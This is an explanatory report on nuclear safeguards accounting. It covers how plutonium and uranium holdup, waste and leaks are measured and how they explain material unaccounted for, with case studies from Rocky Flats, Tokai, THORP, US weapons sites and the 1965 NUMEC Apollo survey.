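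### Measuring through the wall

Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, some of which pass through the wall of a duct. A technician typically holds a detector on a pole against 200 or more points around a plant, for 10 to 20 seconds each (Goetz, Prins and colleagues, 2023, *Results from the First Field Test of a Ruggedized Continuous Holdup Monitor*). A metal sleeve called a collimator limits the detector's field of view. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of Holdup Plant-Wide* (Russo, 2005) describes the standard method for converting the detector's gamma-ray counts into grams.

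The technician first calibrates the detector with a sealed sample of known mass at a known distance, then moves the sample sideways to find how quickly the response falls away from the center. In the plant, the technician has to decide whether the deposit most resembles a point, a line or an area. For a point,

mass = K × C × r²

where K is the calibration constant, C is the count rate and r is the distance to the deposit. For a line, the mass per meter is proportional to r instead of r². For an area that fills the field of view, distance makes no difference.

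Real deposits rarely have any of these shapes. Rebei, Fang and Di Fulvio (2020), in *Quantitative and Three-Dimensional Assessment of Holdup Material*, put two small radioactive sources in a pipe and treated them as a single point, as a technician would after a quick survey. The calculated activity was 4% too low when the sources were together and 26% too low when they were 10 cm apart. (The paper gives the second error as 30% because it divides by the average of the true and calculated values.) Part of the error came from holding the detector only about 10 cm away, but a crowded plant may not have room to move it farther back.

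The detector also picks up gamma rays from neighboring pipes and storage cans. To remove this background, the technician blocks the collimator with a lead or tungsten plug, counts again and subtracts this second count from the first. The technician then corrects for gamma rays that the duct wall absorbs, which requires knowing the wall's thickness.

The deposit also absorbs its own gamma rays. If t is its thickness in grams per square centimeter and μ is the absorption coefficient, the detector registers an apparent thickness of

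(1 − e^(−μt)) ÷ μ

For the main gamma ray of uranium-235, at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), μ in uranium is about 1.5 cm² per gram. A deposit of 0.1 g/cm² therefore looks 7% thinner than it is, and one of 1 g/cm² looks 48% thinner. Tripling the thickness to 3 g/cm² raises the reading by only about a quarter. The technician can correct for thin layers by reversing the formula, but beyond a certain thickness the detector picks up gamma rays only from the outer layer, and the total can hardly be estimated from the count. For low-enriched uranium, the technician can instead measure a more penetrating gamma ray at 1,001 keV, which comes from a decay product of uranium-238, but then needs to know the enrichment to calculate the amount of uranium-235.

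Neutrons penetrate thick deposits and heavy machinery better than gamma rays do, so inspectors often measure plutonium in glove boxes with large slabs of polyethylene containing helium-3 detectors. Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. Counting only neutrons that arrive almost together excludes most of the background, but inspectors still need to know the mix of isotopes to interpret the result. Uranium emits too few neutrons in this way for the method to work, although uranium fluoride deposits in enrichment plants produce enough single neutrons to measure.

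### How accurate the measurements are

The best results come from equipment that experimenters built for the purpose. Pillay and Picard describe trials in which the experimenters mixed a radioactive tracer into the uranium, measured the deposits from outside and then cleaned them out. The outside measurements came within 3 to 12% of the clean-out values for most of the equipment. But some of the error was systematic, since the outside measurement of the precipitator was 10 to 14% too low all three times the experimenters checked it.

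Measurements are less accurate in working plants. *Quantification of 238U Holdup using Iterative, Point-Cloud-Based Compton Imaging*, by researchers at the University of Tennessee, Oak Ridge and the Y-12 weapons plant, puts the uncertainty of the standard method for measuring uranium holdup at plus or minus 50%. Lousteau and Hunneke attribute most of the uncertainty to not knowing how the material is distributed, and describe the traditional methods as more than 30 years old and unrealistic for most deposits. At some spots in Y-12, staff designate a "cleanout zone" and remove the material instead of relying on measurement.

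| Deposit | Error or uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in test equipment, with tracer | 3–12% | Pillay |
| Plutonium on a Los Alamos filter | within 8% of a neutron count | Pillay |
| Uranium in ducts at a San Diego fuel plant | 25–75% | Pillay |
| Uranium, standard method | 50% | *Quantification of 238U Holdup* |

US plants also lacked common rules for calculating the error. In 2007 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US weapons sites, criticized the absence of requirements and standardization across the Department of Energy's plants, according to *Total Measurement Uncertainty in Holdup Measurements at the Plutonium Finishing Plant (PFP)*, a paper from the Hanford site.

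Counting holdup can therefore make a balance look better both by reducing the MUF and by raising the alarm threshold. At the hypothetical plant with dust in its ducts, adding the 4 kg of dust cut the MUF from 7 kg to 3 kg. If the dust measurement has a standard deviation of 50%, or 2 kg, including it also raises sigma MUF from 2.6 kg to 3.3 kg and the alarm threshold from 4.3 kg to 5.4 kg, which lets the operator attribute a larger gap to measurement error.

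### Plutonium in the ducts at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In 1989 a safety review looked into public concerns that accidental chain reactions might have occurred there. The reviewers found no evidence of any, but warned about plutonium in the ventilation ducts. Until then, the staff had surveyed the ducts mainly to protect workers from radiation, and had not calculated how much plutonium was inside. The staff then surveyed about 1,680 meters of duct in five buildings and measured the worst 520 meters in detail. They found 6.75 kg of plutonium, about 13 grams per meter and 84% of a significant quantity, according to the Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for the Defense Nuclear Facility Safety Board Recommendation 90-6* (1990).

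The department required the plant to clean any duct system with more than 400 grams of plutonium. That amount is too small to sustain a chain reaction under any conditions at the plant. To allow for measurement error, the staff doubled each reading before applying the limit. Overestimating the plutonium helps prevent accidents, but it could hide theft if accountants used the doubled figure. The ducts would have held 13.5 kg on paper, and 6.75 kg could have disappeared from elsewhere in the plant without creating any MUF.

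Many ducts ran so close to other equipment that a technician could not stand far enough back to treat them as lines. *Holdup Measurements of Plutonium in Glove Box Exhausts* (Glick, Haas and colleagues, 1991) describes a method for tight spaces. The technician holds a small detector 5 cm below the duct, where the deposit fills the detector's view, and measures the plutonium per square centimeter. A second count, from 5 cm above the duct, covers the duct's full width. The ratio of the two counts gives the width of the strip of dust, and multiplying that width by the plutonium per square centimeter gives the grams per centimeter of duct. The technician repeats this about every 30 cm and adds up the results.

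When crews cleaned four sections, the staff compared the drop in the readings with the plutonium in the material that came out.

| Section | Length | Drop in reading | Plutonium removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 m | 307 g | 302 g |
| 2 | 28 m | 150 g | 124 g |
| 3 | 10 m | 76 g | 76 g |
| 4 | 13 m | 124 g | 122 g |
| **Total** | **80 m** | **657 g** | **624 g** |

The readings were 5% too high overall. Most of the excess was in the second section, where plutonium stored beside the duct raised the first reading but was gone by the second reading. The 5% error is far smaller than 50%, but the comparison covers only the plutonium that the crews removed. Any plutonium left in the duct contributed to both readings and canceled out, and the crews did not try to clean the upper inside surface.

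### The glove boxes at Tokai

Japan's state-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) opened its Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, in October 1988. The plant made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Robotic equipment processed the oxide powder inside 17 glove boxes, each several meters across and about 3 meters high. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick in each box, or about 25 kg in all.

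Staff and IAEA inspectors noticed soon after start-up that much more was accumulating. A 1990 inspection found about 20 kg of holdup, and by the spring of 1994 there was around 70 kg, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*. Three boxes held about 43 kg, nearly ten times the design allowance, while the other 14 averaged about 2 kg each. Workers cleaned the boxes twice a year, but not thoroughly enough to stop the buildup.

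PNC and Los Alamos had built an instrument to measure the plutonium without opening the boxes. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials gave its error as 10%, but some engineers thought it could be 15%. Lyman also puts the uncertainty at about 15% and attributes part of it to bias. He gives the plant's MUF as 69 kg and says that, even if all of it was holdup, the IAEA could not be 95% sure from these measurements that nobody had diverted a significant quantity.

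The arithmetic supports him if the error was 15%. Suppose the instrument had found the full 69 kg. If 15% is one standard deviation, inspectors could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a loss of more than 17 kg. If it is two standard deviations, the limit is 8.5 kg, still just above the significant quantity of 8 kg. At the officials' figure of 10%, the limits are 11 kg and 5.7 kg, so even that error would have let inspectors rule out a loss of 8 kg only if the officials meant two standard deviations.

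The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, remove the plutonium and analyze it chemically. PNC resisted, and the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public on May 9, 1994. The institute called the plutonium unaccounted for. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* quoted the institute's demand that the plant, which was still running, shut down "until the integrity of safeguards is restored".

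Japanese officials rejected the word "missing". "It is there," said the Foreign Ministry's press secretary, Terusuke Terada. Yukiya Amano, a ministry official who later headed the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything. Officials added that inspectors had verified the residues in April, but admitted to not volunteering the problem to the public. A British minister told Parliament that the IAEA had backed the Japanese officials in a May 25 press release, which stated that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing or unaccounted for (Hansard, 1994).

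Both sides were partly right. The instruments showed a large amount of plutonium in the boxes, and even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, thought diversion unlikely. But the IAEA's public assurance was stronger than its measurements justified, as its own request to open the boxes implied. Takagi worried that other countries could suspect diversion as long as the agency could not establish exactly where the plutonium was, and Japan was at the time pressing North Korea to account for a smaller amount.

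After the publicity, PNC agreed to shut the plant and recover the plutonium. It cleaned out and removed old boxes, installed new ones designed to trap less powder, and improved its instruments. Lyman puts the cost, including the new equipment, at $100 million. In November 1996 PNC announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The clean-out therefore accounted for at least 59 kg, or 85% of the gap, which makes a theft of tens of kilograms very implausible. The remainder was no larger than the error in the original measurements, but it could still have exceeded a significant quantity. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, later put the remainder at about 10 kg and reported that officials said they could do no better. The Center called this about three bombs' worth, which assumes roughly 3 kg per bomb instead of the IAEA's 8 kg.

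Holdup was still changing the plant's accounts eight years later. In 2004 the plant recorded an apparent gain of 11.8 kg, according to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a compilation by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, the group Takagi had led. Most of it was plutonium that had stuck to equipment in the glove boxes over the years and that new instruments could now measure. After discussions with the IAEA, the staff added it to the books and transferred 9.4 kg to "retained waste", a category for material that stays on site but no longer counts as inventory. The gain offset earlier apparent losses. It may have included some of the plutonium left unexplained in 1996, but the plant had made more fuel since then, and the entries do not distinguish old deposits from new ones. (Tokai's separate reprocessing plant had a plutonium shortfall of its own.)

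### Opening the equipment

Operators usually start looking for holdup when they already have a gap to explain. Pillay and Picard wrote in 1989 that almost all attempts to measure holdup up to then had been made for this reason. The people measuring it therefore know what result would explain the gap, and an error of 50% gives them wide latitude to reach that result. Removing the deposit and analyzing it in a laboratory gives them much less. If an operator attributes 20 kg to holdup and a thorough clean-out yields 8 kg, holdup does not explain the other 12 kg.

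A clean-out stops production, and Pillay and Picard found production staff reluctant to take the steps needed to identify losses. A clean-out also comes too late to stop a thief. The IAEA's standard goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month. At Tokai, PNC's announcement came two and a half years after the public disclosure, and the problem took eight years to resolve even partially.

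The amount recovered also does not show when the material got stuck. Suppose a plant has an apparent loss of 10 kg in its first year, and a crew recovers 10 kg from the pipes after ten years. The figures match, but the deposit may have grown by 1 kg a year. In that case, only 1 kg of the first year's loss was holdup, and the other 9 kg went somewhere else. Investigators can check by comparing the recovery with the cumulative MUF since the equipment was last clean, which is 10 kg if all the material got stuck in the first year and 19 kg if the deposit grew slowly. Measurement errors over ten years can easily hide that difference, and the comparison is impossible if the records are incomplete. The same problem limits what anyone can infer from the uranium that workers recovered when they dismantled the Apollo plant.

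The composition of a deposit sometimes helps to date it. If a plant processed 93% enriched uranium only in certain years, a deposit of that enrichment must date from those years or later. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the americium in a plutonium deposit shows roughly how long ago someone purified the plutonium, but not when it settled in a duct. Successive layers also mix, which makes dating harder. Russo cites a study of one plant where the share of plutonium-240 in the last material to pass through a production line differed by as much as a factor of two from the average for all the material the line had handled.

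A detector that stays in place could record the build-up as it happens. In September 2023, Goetz and colleagues had two battery-powered detectors installed at Nuclear Fuel Services, a US fuel plant, one on a filter and one on a processing line. Over 19 days both count rates rose, more steeply on the filter. On September 26 the filter reading suddenly dropped by about 120 counts per second, although the plant had not changed the filter. The researchers concluded that someone had probably bumped the detector. Removing uranium from the filter could have caused the same drop, so they plan to add a motion sensor. Many of the specialists at the Oak Ridge workshop doubted that plants would maintain permanently installed detectors, because older systems had become obsolete and now blocked access to good measuring points.

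## Waste, leaks and other process losses

Some of the material missing from a plant has left the process down a drain, up a stack or in a waste drum, or has decayed. This explanation is often right, but it can be harder to check than holdup because the waste may be buried, diluted or set in glass by the time anyone investigates. At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, such losses accounted for most of a 206 kg plutonium shortfall but left 59 kg unexplained.

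### How staff measure each loss

Staff usually collect liquid waste in a tank, stir it, measure the volume and send a sample to the laboratory. A tank of 50,000 liters with 2 milligrams of uranium-235 per liter contains 100 grams, and one such tank a week adds up to 5.2 kg a year. The estimate tends to be too low if solids have settled, because the sample comes from the clearer liquid above them. When the concentration is too low for the laboratory to detect, recording it as zero understates the discard, and recording it as the detection limit overstates it.

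For stack gas, a pump draws a small, known fraction of the exhaust air through a filter paper. If the fraction is one part in 10,000, a milligram on the paper represents 10 grams released. Dust that sticks to the sampling tube never reaches the paper, and air that escapes through a door or roof vent bypasses the sampler, so these estimates also tend to be too low. The amounts released are normally small because the plant's filters catch most of the dust first.

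Solid waste includes rags, gloves, used filters and broken equipment, packed in drums. Technicians measure the drums from outside with gamma-ray or neutron detectors. As with holdup, a thick lump of material absorbs much of its own gamma radiation, so gamma measurements underestimate it. Some plants instead assign a standard value to each drum, and safety staff may prefer a high value, like the doubled readings at Rocky Flats. The Department of Energy acknowledges in *Highly Enriched Uranium* that the quantity in waste has a "very large uncertainty".

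Clerical errors can also distort MUF. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, inspected the Sellafield site in May 2026 and found that a tracking system was counting plutonium-contaminated waste twice, a fault it judged minor (ONR, *Sellafield*, 2026). The effect of such an error depends on which account contains the duplicate. If the area that sends a drum deducts it twice, that area's MUF falls by the contents of the drum, and someone could remove the same amount without the balance showing a loss. If the store that receives the drum adds it twice, the store appears to have lost a drum.

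In scrap recovery, workers dissolve the scrap, extract the uranium and discard the residue. They can measure the residue like other waste, but they may never have known how much uranium the scrap contained, since a sample of dirty scrap can be off by 10%. Suppose the books credit a batch with 20 kg, and the workers recover 17 kg and find 1 kg in the residue. The other 2 kg may never have existed, because sampling can overstate the uranium in a batch as well as understate it. An operator who writes off the 2 kg as a processing loss records a sampling error, or possibly a theft, as a discard.

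Crews can mop up a spill and analyze what they collect. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations pre-consultation draft* limits the term "accidental loss" to irretrievable material, so spilled material that a crew can still recover should stay in the inventory records. Material that has soaked into the floor is harder to measure, and staff may estimate it by subtracting what they recovered from what they think was there. They may do the same after a fire. Finely divided uranium or plutonium metal can ignite in air, but burning only turns it into oxide, which ends up in the ash, on the walls and in the exhaust filters. If 10 kg was present and the crew recovers 9 kg, staff may attribute the last kilogram to the fire. An estimate made by subtraction always closes the balance, so it overstates the loss whenever some of the material went somewhere else.

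Radioactive decay is the one loss that staff can calculate accurately. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that they can ignore the loss, but half of any plutonium-241 turns into americium within about 14 years. A tonne of plutonium containing 10% plutonium-241 loses 4.7 kg in the first year. The usual mistake is to leave the loss out or enter it late. CNIC reported that the Tokai fuel fabrication plant deducted 11.3 kg for decay in 2004 alone because it had started using plutonium from long-term storage. Without that entry, the 11.3 kg would have appeared as MUF.

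### Ten years of wrong waste figures

Suppose the hypothetical plant from the earlier sections really discards 5 kg of uranium-235 a year, and the only error in its accounts is the waste figure. Quantities are in kilograms.

| Waste estimate | Recorded per year | Stolen per year | MUF per year | MUF over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too low | 3 | 0 | +2 | +20 |
| Too high | 8 | 0 | −3 | −30 |
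| Too high, with theft | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the waste estimate is too low, the same 2 kg of MUF appears every year. That is below the plant's alarm threshold of 4.3 kg, so most of the balances would probably pass the test. The cumulative MUF would show the pattern, but someone would have to remeasure the waste to rule out a steady theft.

If the loss estimate is too high, the plant appears to gain 3 kg a year, which worries people less than a loss. But a thief can then take 3 kg a year and leave the MUF at zero. After ten years the thief has 30 kg, more than a significant quantity, without falsifying any records. An employee who controls the waste records could also overstate the waste on purpose to make room for theft. A persistent apparent gain therefore deserves as much investigation as a persistent loss. A trend test might catch a theft that began after some years of apparent gains,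 but the analyst would have to be suspicious of a plant whose accounts had just improved.

### The sludge at Tokai

The Tokai reprocessing plant, which is separate from the fuel plant with the clogged glove boxes, had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that this was 206 kg, or about 3%, less than expected.

The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not a MUF. Power companies use their spent fuel's history in the reactor to calculate how much plutonium it contains. The reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, then measures the plutonium for the first time in the input accountability tank. The science ministry (MEXT) subtracted the measured amounts from the calculated ones and added up the differences to September 2002. Plutonium that left the process before reaching the tank could contribute to the 206 kg but not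 to a MUF based on the tank measurements.

In April the ministry published its final breakdown, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003).

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste that bypassed the input tank | 106 | Analysis of waste tanks and vitrified waste |
| Decay before the fuel reached the tank | 29 | Calculation |
| Plutonium left on the metal cladding | 12 | Neutron measurement |
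| **Explained** | **147** | |
| **Left over** | **59** | |

The largest item was plutonium washed off a filter. The plant filtered the dissolved fuel to remove undissolved particles, and when staff washed the filter, the water carried plutonium-bearing sludge straight to the high-level waste tanks. Staff found 94 kg of plutonium there and calculated that another 17 kg had already gone to be set in glass, for a rounded total of 110 kg. About 4 kg of this had passed through the input tank as normal, leaving 106 kg that had bypassed it.

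Since 1994 the accountants had deducted the plutonium that decayed between the reactor and the tank. The entry for decay applied the same deduction to earlier years. The plant and Los Alamos had developed a neutron detector to measure the plutonium on the cladding.

One reason to believe the figure for the waste tanks is that the IAEA had already found a problem there. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and in 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. Some of the other explanations were less definite at first. In a news agency report that Dawn carried in January 2003, an official gave figures only for the 94 kg in waste water and the 29 kg lost to decay, and said that more plutonium "may have been"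 stuck to fuel tubes or mixed with waste due to be turned into glass. By April the ministry had figures for these as well.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error. That is a poor description of the original 206 kg, because at least 118 kg of it was actual plutonium in waste, but it fits the remaining 59 kg better. MEXT attributed that remainder, 0.9% of the plutonium processed, to errors in the measurements and the reactor calculations, and reported that the IAEA had confirmed the revised figures.

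The ministry is probably right, since a bias of less than 1% in the reactor calculations would be enough to explain the 59 kg discrepancy. A thief would also have had to take the plutonium before the input tank, while it was still mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and nobody can measure the original fuel again. MEXT admitted the correction had taken too long.

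### The leak at THORP

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, had the opposite problem, because its accounts pointed to a real loss and the staff were slow to believe them. On April 20, 2005, a camera inspection found that 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel had leaked into a closed cell, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a safety case study. (Lyman's figure of 190 kg dates from the year of the discovery.)

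The liquid came from a broken pipe on one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming fuel. The tank hung from supports and swayed when its contents were stirred, and this movement probably cracked the pipe through metal fatigue. The designers had been inconsistent about how much the tank could move, and operations changed around 1997 without proper consideration of the effect on the pipes.

Accountants at THORP compared the shippers' figures for the fuel with what the plant measured in the tanks. The difference was normally within 0.45% either way. In August 2004 it reached 0.59%, and later values were 3%, 3.9% and 9%, according to Modern Power Systems' account of the operator's inquiry (which misdates the first sign to August 2005). If the normal range was two standard deviations, measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of 0.59% or more less than once in 200 times. That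 justified a closer look, but not yet a shutdown. Measurement error could not plausibly explain the later values.

The staff had also taken samples from the sump, the low point of the cell where a leak would collect, but did not act on the results. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the sump's liquid-level gauge was stuck. The pipe probably broke completely around January 15, 2005, making the leak much worse, and the leak continued for about three more months.

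According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, partly blamed the eight-month delay in noticing the leak on a failure to ensure that the leak detection equipment was working. The operator's own inquiry blamed a "new plant" culture in which nobody expected THORP to leak. People who believe a plant can't leak will tend to look for an error in the accounts, just as people who trust their colleagues will tend to rule out theft.

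The accounts eventually led the staff to the leak, but they could not tell from the records alone whether the material had leaked or been stolen. The camera showed the liquid on the floor, and recovering it confirmed where the missing material had gone. An operator who attributes a gap to waste from 30 years ago can seldom offer such good evidence.

### Waste and gaps in the US uranium account

By September 1996, the United States had written off 4.9 tonnes of uranium-235 as normal operating losses, separate from an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes. Government sites account for about half of each amount, and commercial fuel companies account for the rest.

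The losses include radioactive solutions in underground tanks, contaminated rags and filters in shallow burial grounds, and liquids left to evaporate in ponds. At Y-12, the weapons plant in Tennessee that wrote off the most, four waste ponds built in 1951 are now under a parking lot. *Highly Enriched Uranium* acknowledges that retrieving and remeasuring old waste might be possible but would take a lot of effort and money.

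One of the department's three explanations for the inventory difference is understated waste, which can be roughly tested with the department's own figures. The last column below shows how large the true waste would have to be relative to the recorded waste to explain a site's whole inventory difference. The other figures are in kilograms of uranium-235.

| Government site | Written off as waste | Inventory difference | True waste needed |
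|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | 1,148 | +1,017 | 1.9 times |
| Portsmouth enrichment plant | 92 | +353 | 4.8 times |
| Rocky Flats | 150 | +308 | 3.1 times |
| Los Alamos | 166 | +116 | 1.7 times |
| Oak Ridge enrichment plant | 6 | +113 | 20 times |
| Nevada Test Site | 115 | +17 | 1.1 times |
| Hanford | 76 | +11 | 1.1 times |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 35 | +6 | 1.2 times |
| Brookhaven | in other sites | −4 | – |
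| Idaho | 142 | −11 | 0.9 times |
| Savannah River | 382 | −422 | impossible |
| Other sites | 102 | +107 | – |
| **All government sites** | **2,414** | **+1,611** | **1.7 times** |

At Y-12, staff would have had to miss almost half of the uranium in the waste. That is a large error, but a believable one for drums and ponds in the 1950s. At Portsmouth they would have had to miss about four-fifths, and at Oak Ridge 95%, so waste is unlikely to be the main explanation at either plant. The department says that poor measurements and less rigorous accounting before the mid-1970s contributed to the gaps across the country. (The enrichment plants also had losses and gains inside the long chains of enrichment equipment, which the department reports separately because very little of that uranium was HEU.)

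Savannah River, Idaho and Brookhaven showed apparent gains. Overstated waste would produce a gain, but it can't explain all of Savannah River's. Even if the site had discarded none of the 382 kg of HEU it recorded as waste, 40 kg of the gain would remain. The site's reactors, which consumed 51 tonnes of uranium-235, are a likelier source. Accountants have to calculate how much fuel a reactor burns, and overestimating it by 0.8% would produce the whole gain. That error is about the same size as the one the Japanese ministry cited at Tokai, though this doesn't prove that the calculation was wrong.

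Even the published totals contained a bookkeeping error. The department had earlier announced a cumulative gain of 43 kg at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant, but that was the figure for 1987 alone. *Highly Enriched Uranium* corrects the cumulative figure to a loss of 113 kg. This correction, which involved no movement of uranium, changed the total by 156 kg, or more than six significant quantities.

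### Recent figures from Japan and Britain

Japan's reprocessing plants had an apparent loss of 3.2 kg of plutonium in 2025, and its fuel fabrication plant had an apparent gain of 0.5 kg, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The reprocessing plants recovered no plutonium that year, so errors in measuring the year's production can't explain the loss. The 3.2 kg is less than 0.1% of the plutonium in stock at those plants, and new measurements of old material could account for it.

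Japan also has 141 kg of plutonium, more than 17 significant quantities, outside its main inventory, in waste or in other forms that it regards as unrecoverable for the time being. Some such material can return to the inventory. In 2025 the reprocessing plants transferred 1.0 kg to retained waste and returned 0.9 kg from retained waste to the inventory.

Britain publishes its figures with the signs reversed, so a minus means an apparent loss. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* reports an apparent gain of 1.1 kg of plutonium at Sellafield. Earlier editions give a loss of 38.2 kg for 2016/17, a gain of 16.8 kg for 2020/21, a loss of 2.9 kg for 2021/22 and a loss of 25.2 kg, just over three significant quantities, for 2022/23. The tables do not include sigma MUF, so readers can't judge whether the 25.2 kg loss is within the expected error.

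Between 1982 and 1989, Sellafield's annual figures ranged from a loss of 1.5 kg to a gain of 9.1 kg, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Five of the seven years showed gains, and the net gain was 21.5 kg. Either chance or a waste estimate that was consistently too high could produce that pattern.

The largest British discrepancy in 2024/25 was at the Capenhurst enrichment site, which had an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes of uranium, none of it highly enriched. The loss was larger than measurement error should produce. ONR says an investigation accounted for all the material and traced the discrepancy to the plant's operating processes.

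Crews are cleaning out the equipment at Sellafield's older Magnox reprocessing plant, which has closed. The accounts have changed from an apparent loss to an apparent gain, as expected when old holdup turns up. But in November 2025 inspectors found that the operator had stopped quantitatively assessing the difference, according to ONR's *Sellafield* (2026), an earlier inspection report with the same title as the one on double-counted waste. ONR considered the risk of losing control of material to be higher in such areas. During a clean-out, a theft would only make the apparent gain smaller, and nobody would notice without an estimate of how large the gain should be. ONR told the operator to resume the statistical analysis or justify doing without it, but still gave the plant its top rating, green.

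## What the 1965 survey of the Apollo plant counted

In November 1965, a team from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, spent 12 days at a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. It wanted to know how much uranium-235 the plant had lost since 1957 and where it had gone. The team's report, *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966), puts the loss at 178 kg. The team attributed 84.2 kg of this to waste, a fire and other known causes, mostly based on rough estimates. It could not account for the other 93.8 kg.

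The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) owned the plant. Its founder and president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, according to Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to a collection of declassified documents. NUMEC's roughly 225 employees converted uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel. They also recovered uranium from the plant's own scrap and from other companies' scrap.

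The AEC owned the uranium, and NUMEC had to pay for most of what it lost. In 1955 the AEC had decided that this liability and severe criminal penalties would make companies careful enough without detailed accounting rules, according to *Review of Accountability Controls Over*, a 1967 study by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The 178 kg was worth about $2.1 million at $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, the price for highly enriched material.

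### Shapiro's buried drums

The AEC sent the team because its Oak Ridge office had taken inventory at Apollo in the spring of 1965 and found about 53 kg missing from a single contract to make fuel particles for a Westinghouse nuclear rocket project. Shapiro gave the commissioners his explanation on August 10. The minutes of that meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Summary Notes of Meeting with Representatives of the Nuclear Materials Equipment Corporation* (1965), put the shortage at 52 kg.

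Shapiro told them that the uranium was in the ground. The process had been messier than NUMEC expected, and workers had cleaned up with large numbers of paper wipes, which they packed into drums and buried. The company's radiation safety staff had assured him that the drums held very little uranium, but he had since heard that one used wipe could hold a gram of uranium-235. According to the minutes, a shift of eight attendants used about three wipes, and three shifts worked every day of the week. If each attendant used three wipes, and each wipe held a gram, the wipes would have taken up 72 grams a day, or 52 kg in two years, about as long as the contract lasted. If the whole shift used only three, 52 kg would have taken 16 years.

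Shapiro also had some indirect evidence. Since April 1964, NUMEC had been burning similar waste instead of burying it, and had recovered uranium worth $111,000 from 17,000 pounds of it. He estimated that the 905 buried drums contained another 27,000 pounds of waste. But he agreed with AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg that the two lots were not really comparable, because the recovered uranium was only about 10% enriched and the missing uranium was 93% enriched. Douglas George, who ran the AEC's nuclear materials division, said that in the agency's experience nobody had left so much uranium in burnable waste. Shapiro admitted that he should have told the inspectors about the drums in April. He said he had been too embarrassed, because burying so much uranium was "completely out of order".

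That fall NUMEC dug up its 1962 and 1963 burial pits while AEC staff watched. A bulldozer cleared the soil, a mechanical digger lifted out the waste, and workers sorted it by hand and burned what was combustible. The 1962 pit yielded 0.3 kg of uranium-235. By the time of the survey, workers had recovered 1.1 kg from about a fifth of the recoverable material in the 1963 pit, so the team multiplied by five and listed 5.5 kg in the inventory.

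The General Accounting Office reported that 7.4 kg was finally recovered from the pits. The team's estimate of 5.8 kg for the two pits was about a fifth too low, which is reasonable for an extrapolation from such mixed waste. Shapiro was right that the drums contained far more uranium than his staff had believed, but 7.4 kg is only 14% of the 52 kg he was trying to explain.

### The stock on hand

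The team used the standards that the AEC normally applied to its own facilities. According to the report, a company that paid for its losses would not usually have faced "such an intensive scrutiny". The balance, in kilograms of uranium-235, was as follows.

| | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Received since 1957 | 14,693 |
| Shipped since 1957 | 13,993 |
| On hand, October 31, 1965 | 522 |
| **Total loss** | **178** |

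NUMEC had reported losses of 149 kg. The company later argued that the comparison was unfair because its last report based on a stocktaking was more than six months old, and it had kept processing uranium, and losing some, since then.

In a letter to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1966) stated that the 178 kg of uranium ranged from slightly enriched to more than 93% enriched. The survey did not establish how much of this total, or of the unexplained 93.8 kg, was highly enriched. People nonetheless often describe the 178 kg as highly enriched uranium, as Mattson does.

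The team drew up its own list of about 2,300 entries to arrive at the 522 kg on hand, but it took the uranium content of nearly all of them from NUMEC's data. Only 5.2 kg, or 1% of the total, came from the team's own measurements. The entries added up to 521.2 kg, which the team rounded up to 522. Because this rounding added almost a kilogram to the stock, the decimal in 93.8 means very little.

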